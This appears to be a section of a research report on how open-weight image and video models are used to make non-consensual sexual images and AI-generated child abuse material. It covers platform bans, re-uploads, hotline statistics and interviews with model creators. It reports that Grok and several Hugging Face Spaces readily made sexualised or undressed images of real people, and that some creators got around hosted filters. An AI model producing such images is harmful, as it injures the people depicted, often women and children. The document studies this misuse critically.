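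Civitai also struggled to apply the rule on its own site. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) examined 4,847 "bounties" posted from October 2023 to January 2025, in which users offered the site's virtual currency, Buzz, to anyone who made what they requested. Most of the requests were for adapters. The researchers identified 323 requests for depictions of real people, of which 290 targeted women. They classed 24 of the 323 as NSFW, all of which broke Civitai's rules. On ten of those 24, the site hadn't displayed its standard notice that depictions of real people must be work-safe.

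The rule changed in May 2025 after Civitai came under pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites. As a smaller concession, Civitai had first banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from earning money from depictions of real people, and made those depictions harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It lost its card processor anyway. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership from 23 May.

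On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including harmless ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) lists private individuals, celebrities and fan art of film characters who look like the actor, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Civitai described the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the removals that week.

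The announcement also cited the Take It Down Act, a US law on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act. These laws may have influenced the decision, but the payment companies better explain its timing and breadth. The Take It Down Act covers people who publish intimate images and sites that host them, so it gave Civitai no obvious reason to delete a model that makes non-intimate images of Harrison Ford. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might allow some models of real people to return.

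The ban affected a large part of the site. In January 2025 Civitai had flagged 33,804 adapters, about 15% of those in Wagner and Cetinic's collection, as depicting real people. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* predicted that all 35,000 models in the institute's study would disappear. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Wagner and Cetinic later found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models. That total may include models uploaded after January or ones Civitai hadn't flagged by then.

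404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and depictions of celebrities under the same pressure from payment companies. That pressure brought about changes within weeks, after years of criticism had failed to do so. Neither Stability AI's licence nor its acceptable use policy seems to have played any part.

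### Where the deleted models went

Users began to organise an archive when Civitai hinted at new rules. When the site announced them, it gave uploaders a short grace period before removing their models. Users downloaded models of real people and uploaded the copies to Hugging Face, some using software that transferred files in batches. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models there. The great majority were of female celebrities, although two depicted Vladimir Putin.

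The uploaders gave the files generic names, so nobody could tell from the Hugging Face page whom a model depicted. A separate website connected the old Civitai entries to the new copies, so anyone who knew about the site could find the models easily. Hugging Face's moderators could have missed them if they had read only titles and descriptions.

Hugging Face could also have looked for the models by comparing the digital fingerprints in Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models with those of files on its own servers. Exact matching would have missed any file that someone had altered, but it would have taken little effort as a first step. Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions about whether it planned to moderate the models. The models were still available more than a week after the report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

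The 5,000 copies amount to about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted. Others may survive on private computers or in closed groups, since the figure covers only copies that a reporter could trace through the archive's index. Archivists also had reason to save the most popular models first, so the traced models may have accounted for much more than a tenth of the use.

Still, some models probably did become unavailable to most people. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to significantly hamper people who made NCII, "at least temporarily". Storage was probably not much of an obstacle for the archivists. If an adapter is 100 megabytes, 50,000 of them take up five terabytes, which fits on one large home hard drive. The short grace period probably limited what they saved more than storage did, so a platform that wants a removal to last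 should probably not announce it in advance.

Wagner and Cetinic conclude that files released this way "cannot be fully recalled" when a platform tightens its rules. After a ban, the platform can delete the file from its own server, which ends new downloads from that page. It can't delete copies that people have already downloaded, or stop those people from uploading the file to another platform, where different moderators have to find it again.

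Each re-upload has to be found again, but deleting a model also makes it harder for the next user to get. Someone who could once type a name into Civitai now has to know about the archive and hope it saved the right model, or train a replacement. Training one is quick, so this doesn't delay a determined person for long, though someone acting on impulse may give up.

Nobody appears to have measured whether people made fewer abusive images after the ban. The available figures are file counts, and deleting 50,000 files could have reduced abuse a lot or very little, depending on who had already downloaded them.

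Later checks suggest that neither platform has solved the problem. Ghosh and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that depictions of real people, both explicit and safe-for-work, still appeared to be on Civitai. This shows that enforcement was incomplete, but they gave no count to show by how much.

Hugging Face removed some of the tools that journalists had reported in 2025. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found a year later that it still hosted many others. One user had posted more than a dozen adapters explicitly intended for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics. Most of the users Transformer had identified a year earlier still had their accounts, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content. The platform's policy already forbade sexual content created without explicit consent.

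### Grok and the limits of hosted access

People can also misuse a model on a large scale without obtaining its weights. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and available through his social network, X. The company runs the image model on its own servers. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to edit photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or less.

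Kamachee and colleagues had examined Grok's video generator a few weeks earlier. In their sample of Reddit forums, it accounted for 12.7% of the results about NSFW video, even though xAI had deliberately allowed sexual content. Relative to its share of SFW discussion, people used it for NSFW video much less than they used Wan or Stable Video Diffusion. A prediction of abuse of Grok's image editor based on those figures would have been badly wrong by January.

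The researcher Genevieve Oh found that Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026, according to an NBC News report that Kamachee and colleagues cite. 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt* gives a total of about three million between the last week of 2025 and the first week of 2026.

Spread over 14 full days, three million images average about 8,900 an hour, more than the 7,751 that Kamachee and colleagues describe as the peak. The counts probably covered different sets of images or defined "sexualised" differently. Neither is a count of nude images, and a picture of someone in a bikini may count as sexualised without meeting a legal definition of NCII. But both figures amount to thousands of images an hour.

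This happened on a service whose owner had all the controls that Stability AI gave up when it released its weights. The owner could have switched the feature off at any time. The service's safeguards were inadequate for a tool that millions of people could use without technical skill, a suitable computer or a downloaded file.

Governments could also put pressure on one identifiable company. Michigan Public reported that several countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia and the UK, opened investigations or imposed temporary bans. The company's response was only partial at first. According to a January NBC headline, X had limited some sexual deepfakes "but Grok will still make the images".

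By July 2026, the free version of Grok returned an error when NPR asked it to put a woman in a bikini, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. This was one prompt on one version, and the error could have been a deliberate block or a service failure. Chatbots from Google and OpenAI refused the same request. Updates to both companies' image tools in 2025 had let users undress people down to bikinis, so the companies had evidently tightened their rules since then.

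A company that hosts its model can make such a change for every user at once, which Stability AI can't do for version 1. But even a host can't retrieve images that people have already saved or shared.

Open-weight models can also be offered through hosted access. Hugging Face's Spaces feature lets visitors use a model in their web browser instead of downloading it. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics tested nine highly ranked Spaces for editing images. Seven readily undressed a picture of a clothed woman in response to a simple request, according to a letter to Hugging Face published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) records that the tools did this without anyone having to bypass a safeguard.

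The original developers of those models may have been unable to prevent this use of their weights, but Hugging Face could have done so by filtering the requests or removing the Spaces. Removing a Space would at least keep the tool from visitors who have neither the hardware nor the skill to run the model themselves.

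## Counts of derivative models, abusive images and reports

A count of deleted or archived models doesn't show how many abusive images people make with them. Outsiders can count only what they can see, such as files on hosting platforms, pictures on public forums and material reported to hotlines. They have found a great deal of abuse this way. But each count has its own rules about what to include, and people have misread some widely repeated figures.

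### Models of real people on Civitai

Hawkins and colleagues counted derivative models of real people on Civitai before the site banned such models in May 2025. Uploaders on Civitai can tag a model as depicting a celebrity. The researchers collected every model with this tag up to December 2024 and found 34,439, which people had downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site launched in November 2022.

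This method misses models of real people that uploaders didn't tag, and it includes other models that they tagged by mistake. The total is probably still about right, because Civitai's own flag for adapters of real people gave a similar number, 33,804, in January 2025.

By December 2024, users were adding almost 2,400 of these models a month. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, which produced better pictures than earlier open-weight models and was cheap to adapt. During the research, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes hosted image models.

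A few accounts did much of the uploading. Of the 2,804 accounts that had posted such a model, one had posted 975, and about half had posted only one model. Downloads were also uneven: the 100 most popular models, 0.3% of the total, received about 10% of the downloads. Of those 100, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups.

The researchers' finding that 96% of the models depict women comes from a separate sample. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, and dropped copies and models with few downloads. After reading the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349, they judged that 2,083 were meant to depict a real person. Of these, 2,008 depicted women.

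Hawkins and colleagues' study shows that people downloaded models of real women millions of times, and that making one takes little money or skill, but it can't show how many of those downloads led to NCII. About 14.5% of the models tagged as celebrities also had a suggestive tag, but only 77 had a tag for nudity. Civitai banned explicit images of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise sexual uses. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images with the models.

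### Sexual images on one forum

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) counted abusive images on one board of 4chan, a forum where most people post anonymously. Users of this board post a photograph of someone and ask others to turn it into a sexual image or video. The researchers collected 80,366 posts from the board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. The posts contained 49,874 media files, including the original photographs and jokes, so the researchers had to identify which were AI-generated sexual images of real people.

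The researchers first used an automatic filter to discard images that weren't sexual. A commercial detector from the company Hive then flagged 13,539 of the remaining images as likely AI-generated. This detector tends to miss photographs in which software has replaced only the clothes, because most of the picture is still real. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier to detect these, and it found another 2,363. They counted all 8,203 videos because more than 98% of a random sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content. The total was 24,105 items in 41 days, or nearly 600 a day.

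| Step | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Discarding images that aren't sexual | No figure for this forum |
| Detecting AI-generated images | No figure for this forum |
| Detecting photographs with replaced clothes | No errors on 42 test images |
| Counting every video | More than 98% correct in a sample of 200 |
| Telling celebrities from other people | 88% correct on 100 test images |
| Identifying the model that made an item | No figure |

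The perfect score on 42 images doesn't show that the classifier is error-free, since one that is wrong 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of achieving it. But this classifier supplied only a tenth of the total, so its errors can't change the result much. Hive's detector supplied more than half. The research that Cui and colleagues cite for its accuracy compared AI-generated images with human art, and the detector may do better or worse on amateur photographs.

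The researchers found that 55.8% of the items depicted people who weren't celebrities. They treated anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one social media platform as a celebrity. They classified the items by questioning Google's Gemini model in two rounds, first asking it to recognise the face and then to check its answer against the whole picture.

Gemini made 12 errors in 100, so it isn't certain that most of the people depicted were private individuals. If all the errors were celebrities Gemini failed to recognise, the true share of non-celebrities would be about 44%. If it made mistakes equally often in both groups, the share would be about 58%. Missed celebrities may be the more common error, because the researchers told Gemini to name a celebrity only if it was very confident.

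The requests are better evidence. The researchers identified 16,876, of which 12,615 (75%) concerned people who weren't celebrities. Some of these will be wrong too, but a similar error rate would still leave a majority. At least 22.6% of all requests led to an image or video of the person. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers matched requests to results by comparing faces, which doesn't work when a face is unclear.

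Cui and colleagues describe the 55.8% as a shift from 4.7% in earlier research. The comparison is weak because one earlier study covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets, and another covered public collections of models. On a board where users can request anyone, more of the targets will be classmates, colleagues and former partners. The study shows that private individuals are now common targets, but not how quickly that happened.

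### Which models made them

Hive's detector also returns a ranked list of models that might have made an image, and the researchers took the first name on the list. This method attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family, including SDXL, and 15% to Flux. For each video, they checked five random frames and took the most frequent answer. Alibaba's Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos, and HunyuanVideo was second with 7.3%.

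These percentages are uncertain because nobody has published an error rate for this step. A detector can identify only models it was trained to recognise, and it might mistake a heavily modified derivative for something else. The 42% also leaves out the photographs with replaced clothes, because the detector couldn't attribute those reliably.

Still, a separate count supports the same conclusion. Users of the board shared 4,216 working links to derivative models, either directly or through guides. SDXL was the base for 36% of these models and Flux for 30%. People most likely use the models they share add-ons for, so Stable Diffusion was evidently still a main tool for this kind of abuse in early 2026, more than three years after its first release.

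The links also give some idea of how often deleted models remain available elsewhere. Cui and colleagues identified 1,451 of the linked models as NSFW from their publishers' descriptions. Nearly all of these were available from one archive, and 63% of the archived models had disappeared at least once from the platform that originally hosted them.

For video, Kamachee and colleagues had tried another method a few months earlier. Besides searching Civitai and its archive for ten open-weight video models, they searched six Reddit forums, three for NSFW content and three for ordinary content, and separately counted videos on Civitai. For each place, they calculated a model's share of the NSFW results and its share of the ordinary ones, then divided the first by the second:

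ratio = share of NSFW results ÷ share of ordinary results

A ratio above 1 means the model appears more prominently in NSFW results than in ordinary ones. The table gives each model's share of the NSFW results, with this ratio in brackets.

| Model | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% (2.54) | 62.0% (1.50) | 94.1% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% (1.90) | 7.8% (0.89) | No data |
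| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% (0.70) | 15.9% (0.67) | 4.9% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (0.04) | 5.9% (2.33) | 1.0% (0.17) |
| SeedVR2 | 0% (0) | 0.1% (0.82) | No data |
| CogVideoX | 0.6% (0.08) | 0.7% (0.85) | 0.02% (0.61) |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 2.3% (0.30) | 4.0% (0.71) | No data |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 4.7% (0.46) | No data | No data |
| Cosmos | 0.1% (0.01) | 3.0% (0.83) | No data |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% (0.05) | 0.7% (0.05) | No data |

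Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use Wan, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video disproportionately for NSFW content. The table clearly supports this only for Wan, whose ratio is above 1 in all three columns. LTX-Video looks disproportionately NSFW among models on Civitai and its archive, but hardly appears in NSFW discussions on Reddit. The results for Stable Video Diffusion and HunyuanVideo also vary by source.

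Search results also don't measure use directly. For example, a Reddit complaint that a model is useless for pornography adds to its NSFW count. The researchers also assumed that NSFW use in general indicates how much a model is used to create NCII, which may not hold for every model. But their main result, that Wan was the leading open-weight model for sexual videos, agrees with the forum study, in which a different team used quite different methods.

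### Abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation finds

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that supplies lists of known abuse images, employs analysts who look at suspected CSAM and decide whether it is illegal under UK law. In January 2026 it announced a 26,362% rise in realistic AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives the numbers behind it. The analysts had found 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025:

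(3,440 − 13) ÷ 13 × 100 ≈ 26,362%

The increase of 3,427 videos is real and serious, and the IWF put about two-thirds of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. But the percentage increase depends almost entirely on the 2024 count of 13. If analysts had found 26 videos that year, the rise would have been about 13,000%, even with the same number of videos in 2025.

The growth within 2025 is more informative. The IWF (2025) found 1,286 of these videos in the first half of that year, which leaves about 2,150 for the second half, an increase of roughly two-thirds.

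The charity published several other figures for the same year, with very different growth rates. In *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), it counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos, up 14%. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) is based on the number of reports containing such material, and one report can lead to many files.

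| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,440 | +26,362% |
| Reports containing AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI-generated images and videos | about 7,040 (calculated) | 8,029 | +14% |
| AI-generated still images | about 7,030 (calculated) | 4,586 | about −35% (calculated) |

The last row can be calculated from the others if the IWF counted the same way in both years. The number of still images apparently fell by about a third, while the number of videos rose sharply. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that offenders made fewer images, because a few finds can change the annual total. One website can hold thousands of files, and the IWF has seen offenders produce large sets of pictures of the same child.

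The number of still images then rose sharply. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 in those six months. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares this with 4,512 in all of 2025, though the IWF's annual figure is 4,586. Because 2025 was a low year for still images, this comparison makes the longer trend look steeper than it was. The monthly rate in early 2026 was nearly three times that of 2025 and a little less than twice that of 2024.

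*AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025, or 1%, were AI-generated. Of the AI-generated images, 23% fell into the most severe category, compared with 15% of the others.

The true share could be higher, because analysts can only count the AI-generated images they recognise. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), the clues they use include obvious mistakes in the picture. Better models make fewer mistakes. The IWF notes that many AI-generated images used to look polished and airbrushed, but that by 2025 some were as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs. Analysts may therefore count some AI-generated images as real, and this is likely to happen more often as models improve.

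The British service Report Remove lets people under 18 report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 involved illegal material. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these images may come from ordinary photo editing rather than AI. The numbers are small, but each report came from a child who knew about the image, which isn't true of most of the files that analysts find.

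### What 1.5 million reports to NCMEC contained

NCMEC, the US clearing house, publishes much larger numbers. It received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. If these figures were counts of AI-generated abuse, they would show a more than 300-fold increase in two years.

Most of the 2025 reports did not involve anyone generating an image. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of them after scanning its training data. It removed the material before training but didn't give details of where it came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon told Engadget that it knew of no case in which its models had generated CSAM (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

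People misread Amazon's reports from the first half of 2025 partly because NCMEC did not break down its total of 485,000 AI-related reports. The mistake went uncorrected for about six months, according to Pfefferkorn's letter on the Stanford CIS website. Techdirt later reported that nearly 80% of the 485,000 reports involved no AI-generated CSAM.

NCMEC now separates the reports by type. The table uses the figures for 2025 from NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

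| Content of the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM in Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | more than 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| A user trying to generate it by uploading a file and typing a prompt | more than 30,000 |
| A user engaging with or altering a CSAM file with an AI tool, without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |
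| Other exploitation, for example through chat | more than 3,000 |
| A connection with AI, but too little information to classify it | more than 133,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines the third, fourth and fifth rows to count more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. That is a much better measure of abuse than 1.5 million. But about 80% of these reports come from the fifth row, in which someone put an existing abuse file into an AI tool and may have made a new abuse image of a real victim or nothing at all.

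Most of these reports must concern hosted services, because companies can't see what people do with a downloaded model. If someone makes a picture at home and posts it, the website might find it and report it to NCMEC, but the report may not show how the person made it.

NCMEC's staff also label the files they receive. From 2023 to 2025 they identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the files had marked only about 11,000. Companies also ticked the AI box on hundreds of thousands of reports that contained no AI-generated images. The 158,000 is probably the best available count of AI-generated abuse files in NCMEC's reports. It is small compared with the 55.7 million images and videos of all kinds that companies sent in 2025 alone.

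### Fraud, politics and cybercrime

These studies and hotlines were designed to count sexual imagery. None identifies an open-weight model behind a financial fraud, a political deception or a cyberattack, but this doesn't suggest that other misuse is rare, and they do contain a few indirect clues about it.

Hawkins and colleagues looked up the occupations of the people depicted in the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai. They found 46 models of film and television actors, 25 of musicians, 14 of performers in pornography, 13 of internet personalities and two of groups. None depicted a politician. People who download celebrity models apparently have little interest in faking political speeches. But one person with one model can make a deceptive video that millions of voters see, so a count of models is a poor guide to the danger of political deception.

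Sexual extortion is the closest thing to fraud in the hotline figures. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture and the offender generated one to use as blackmail. In 2025 it received more than 80,000 reports of sexual extortion. Reports in which the offender wanted money averaged 137 a day, up 37% from 2024. The published totals don't separate cases that involved AI, so they don't show whether generated images contributed to the rise. Offenders can also extort children without AI, by persuading them to send real pictures.

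Attribution is also likely to be harder for text and code than for images. A phishing email is short, and the sender can edit it or combine text from several sources. Even if an investigator were sure a machine wrote it, the text might not show whether the sender used a hosted chatbot or a downloaded model. A criminal who advertises a chatbot to other criminals may name the model behind it, but has an incentive to exaggerate.

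Laboratory tests don't measure how often models are misused. For example, OpenAI retrained its open-weight model to be as good as possible at cybersecurity and measured what an attacker might achieve with it, but didn't measure how many attackers were using such models.

### How much use is lawful

Calculating the proportion of use that is abusive requires knowing the total amount of use. The best available figures are for derivative models rather than images. Hawkins and colleagues recorded which models in their sample from Hugging Face and Civitai depicted a real person and which had names that advertised sexual content. Some models did both, so the last row of this table subtracts the overlap.

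| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative models examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Depict a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Advertise sexual content in the name | 411 (4%) | 208 (5%) |
| Neither (calculated) | 9,897 (90%) | 3,009 (69%) |

Most derivative models therefore showed no sign of either purpose. On Civitai, models of real people accounted for 8.5% of downloads of Stable Diffusion derivatives and 21% of downloads of Flux derivatives.

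These figures aren't rates of misuse. A model of an actress may produce only harmless portraits, and a model for sexual images may depict adults who don't exist, which is lawful in many places. Someone can also use a general-purpose model with an innocent name to make NCII. The sample left out any model whose name didn't mention Stable Diffusion or Flux, so it may well have missed models named only after the real people they depict.

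The result also depends heavily on the definition. Only 3% of the Stable Diffusion derivatives that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai had sexual names, but the counts by Kamachee and colleagues imply that uploaders had tagged about a third of the site's version 1 derivatives as NSFW. Both figures could be correct, since many models that can produce nudity don't have sexual names.

Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 adapters and downloaded 600 million images and videos through its site in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. These totals don't separate lawful from unlawful use, and they cover only activity on the site. Nobody has a comparable total for people running models at home.

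Without knowing the total number of images made with downloaded models, no one can say whether one in a hundred or one in a million is abusive. A developer can reasonably point out that most visible derivatives look harmless, but this doesn't reduce the number of victims, and a small share of a very large number of images can still be a lot of abuse.

### From files to victims

Public counts leave out what people do in private. On the 4chan board, some of the most active producers used their free images to advertise paid work and gave contact details for private messaging services. Cui and colleagues couldn't observe those private exchanges. Their figures also exclude people who made an image for themselves and never posted it. The person shown in such an image may never find out about it, but could still be harmed if it leaks.

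Double counting, by contrast, inflates the numbers. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025, only 48% were unique, and of the 26.3 million videos, only 28% were. Those figures cover all kinds of abuse material, so the proportion for AI-generated files could be quite different. Hawkins and colleagues may have counted some models twice, because they kept models that might appear on both Hugging Face and Civitai. On the 4chan board, sexual images of one celebrity turned up in 38 threads. Nobody knows how far these duplicates offset the private images that researchers miss.

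Connecting a number to a particular developer is even harder. The totals from NCMEC and the IWF don't show which model made an image, so they can't be divided between Stability AI, its competitors and the companies that offer hosted access. The forum study names models, but it covers one board for six weeks and relies on a detector with an unknown error rate. It is good evidence that people use Stable Diffusion and Wan to make NCII, but it doesn't reliably show what share of all NCII comes from either.

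A count of files is also a poor measure of how many people are affected. Cui and colleagues found about 10,700 items depicting some 2,700 celebrities, an average of four each, but the ten most frequent targets accounted for 16% of these items. They could not give a similar figure for items depicting private individuals, which were spread over many more names and faces. One fake picture that reaches a girl's whole school adds only one to the total, but it may harm her more than a hundred pictures on an obscure forum harm a film star.

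According to NCMEC, more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM were identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. This figure is the closest to a count of people harmed, and also one of the smallest. Identifying a victim takes an investigation, so there are certainly more. The published figure doesn't show which model each offender used, or whether it ran on a company's server or at home.

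## Interviews with people who modify and share models

Several research teams have asked people who adapt models what they have read, what they intend, and whether they feel responsible for what others do with their work. Counts of files and reports can't show any of this. The answers matter because a developer that relies on a model card and a licence needs these people to read both and pass them on.

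### What 19 creators of image models wanted

Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 adults in the United States who had each retrained an existing image model and shared the result online. The researchers recruited them by advertising on hosting platforms and social media, writing to active creators named on public lists, and asking participants to tell others. Seventeen had other full-time jobs and made models as a hobby. One, a hair designer, had made a model for Afro hairstyles. Another had trained his on Korean dress because Stable Diffusion XL sometimes drew a Japanese kimono when he asked for a hanbok.

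The researchers showed the participants a set of rules based on Civitai's safety policy. Everyone agreed that models for making child sexual abuse images, or realistic pictures of identifiable people, could cause harm once they were public. Twelve wanted platforms to ban such models outright, while seven objected to strict rules. One of the seven made football memes from photographs of players and thought a ban on depicting real people would be unfair to him. Another participant, who remarked that "ethics are boring", blamed sexually offensive models on audience demand.

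The creators also wanted platforms to reward original work and give them legal ownership of their models. Some hoped to earn money each time somebody used one. But they often trained their models on other people's artwork, collected from the internet without checking its licence.

Most of the creators interviewed considered themselves responsible for a model until they released it, and users responsible after that. One freelancer said it was his job to build a model safely, but "users should be responsible how they use it". Creators generally learned of misuse only if somebody reported it. One had come across pornographic images that other people had made with his model against his wishes.

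### Documentation as self-protection

Some of the creators checked a base model's licence and model card before building on it. But when they documented their own models, they typically explained permitted uses and how to give credit, not how they had trained the model.

Kang and colleagues also showed interviewees a mock-up of a tool for disclosing a model's base, training data and safety checks. Eight saw it mainly as a way to control what happened to their models after release. One said it would "protect my reputation". Some liked having a visible mark on generated images because it would advertise their work, but one worried that it might expose sources a creator would rather keep private.

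Six participants shared models only with small groups they trusted, where they felt less need to write disclaimers. The rules in these groups were mostly about giving credit and not copying each other. One participant said his group didn't strictly enforce its ban on explicit models unless a model harmed a member.

Even a conscientious creator may not know enough about the base model to warn users of its risks. One participant found harmful content in other people's models while combining them, and began testing models before using them. Another tried a set of prompts on several models and picked the safest. Such checks can catch obvious problems, but they don't show what a model learned in training or what it might do after further fine-tuning. Many models on Civitai also combine several others, so their makers may be unable to identify every component or pass on every warning.

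Kang and colleagues didn't record which base models the participants used, so their study can't show whether a better model card from the original developer would have led to better documentation of modified versions.

*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem among 17 people in the United States and Europe who document generative models, mostly language models, on Hugging Face or GitHub. The study also examined documents from nine of these people. In one unusually thorough model card, the writers acknowledged that they knew too little about the base model to trace the limitations their own model had inherited.

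The participants doubted that many people read model cards. One, who fine-tunes image models, found long cards too time-consuming and preferred to experiment. Another said that users of his storytelling model skipped the documentation and asked him questions on Discord. Two had worked on detailed sections about bias and limitations and got little or no response, though that doesn't prove that nobody read them. Tang and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a study of documentation probably care about it more than most. Other developers may well read and write less of it.

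Some participants used documentation to disclaim liability. One team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card so people would know "we are not liable for anything". Another participant thought documentation "doesn't prevent any risk", because the risk lay with whoever used the model.

A participant at a company called his predictions of misuse "a speculative guess". He often consulted the company's legal advisers, who told him about kinds of misuse he hadn't considered. A model card can therefore omit a risk that someone else in the same company knows about.

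### Making sexual content with AI

For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 adults in 13 countries who make sexual images, text or audio with AI. Most were men. Eleven had coding experience, eight worked in the technology industry and two were sex workers. Sixteen of the 22 who made visual content had assembled their own image-making systems, often from openly released models and adapters. Those who wrote erotic stories or role-played with chatbots more often used hosted models and found ways around the restrictions.

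Much of the participants' work involved invented characters. They wanted to explore fantasies that existing pornography didn't cover, make art, learn technical skills, earn money or find company. One had used role-play to think about gender identity, and a disabled artist could now make erotic art without relying on volunteers. Some valued the privacy of running a model at home. These are enthusiasts' accounts of their own hobby, but they show why a developer can't treat every sexual use as abuse.

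Most participants said they wouldn't make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). One, who had built an image generator, said users asked for an "undressing" feature more than any other. This developer refused to add it and didn't let users upload photographs. Another participant turned down a customer who wanted sexual images of a female relative.

Three participants disclosed that they had made NCII. They and others described using ready-made apps, face-swapping, fine-tuning and ways around a hosted model's filters.

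- One tested AI systems for a security company and posted fake pornography of public figures, supposedly to show that the models were unsafe. The posts said little or nothing beyond the name of the model.
- Another was bored with ordinary pornography and made an adapter of a celebrity that nobody else had made, then shared it. Later in the interview, when asked about boundaries, this person denied having made any sexual content.
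- A third trained an adapter for a client who supplied a folder of photographs of a stranger, and "never followed up" on what the client did with it.

None of the three said they had wanted to hurt anyone, and none discussed the harm to the people depicted. Another participant defended a friend who made sexual cartoons of people he knew. The participant thought realistic images would be worse, and that what people looked at in private didn't affect others.

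Some members of the public make a similar distinction. Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. Respondents strongly objected to anyone making these without their consent and objected even more strongly to sharing them, but some were more accepting of people who sought them out.

### Open-source norms about harm

The belief that responsibility passes to the user is older than Stable Diffusion. In June 2022, two months before the model's release, *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reported interviews with 11 people involved in an open-source project for making face-swap videos. The project's leaders publicly opposed non-consensual pornography and banned people from their chat server for even discussing explicit content.

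Its licence, however, allowed anyone to use the software for any purpose, a right that free-software advocates call "Freedom 0". In Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil?* (2022), Widder explains that the Free Software Foundation argues against forbidding even torture in a licence, because nobody could enforce the ban. The licences for Stable Diffusion break with this tradition by listing banned uses.

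Many of the 11 interviewees felt they could do little about misuse. One leader said the licence left the project with very limited control, although he had helped choose that licence. Others argued that somebody else would have built the software anyway, or that they were no more to blame for misuse than a paint manufacturer is for an offensive painting.

Participants disagreed about how well technical barriers would work. A leader expected people to remove any filter and move to a copy of the project that had no ethical rules. Another participant thought a filter would still stop many people who wanted pornography, because they cared only about the result and lacked the skill to alter the code.

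The leaders' main sanction was to refuse technical help. But one of them sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the software for pornography, and chose to overlook it because the reports helped him fix bugs. This is a single case, but it suggests that developers who get more information about misuse won't always act on it.

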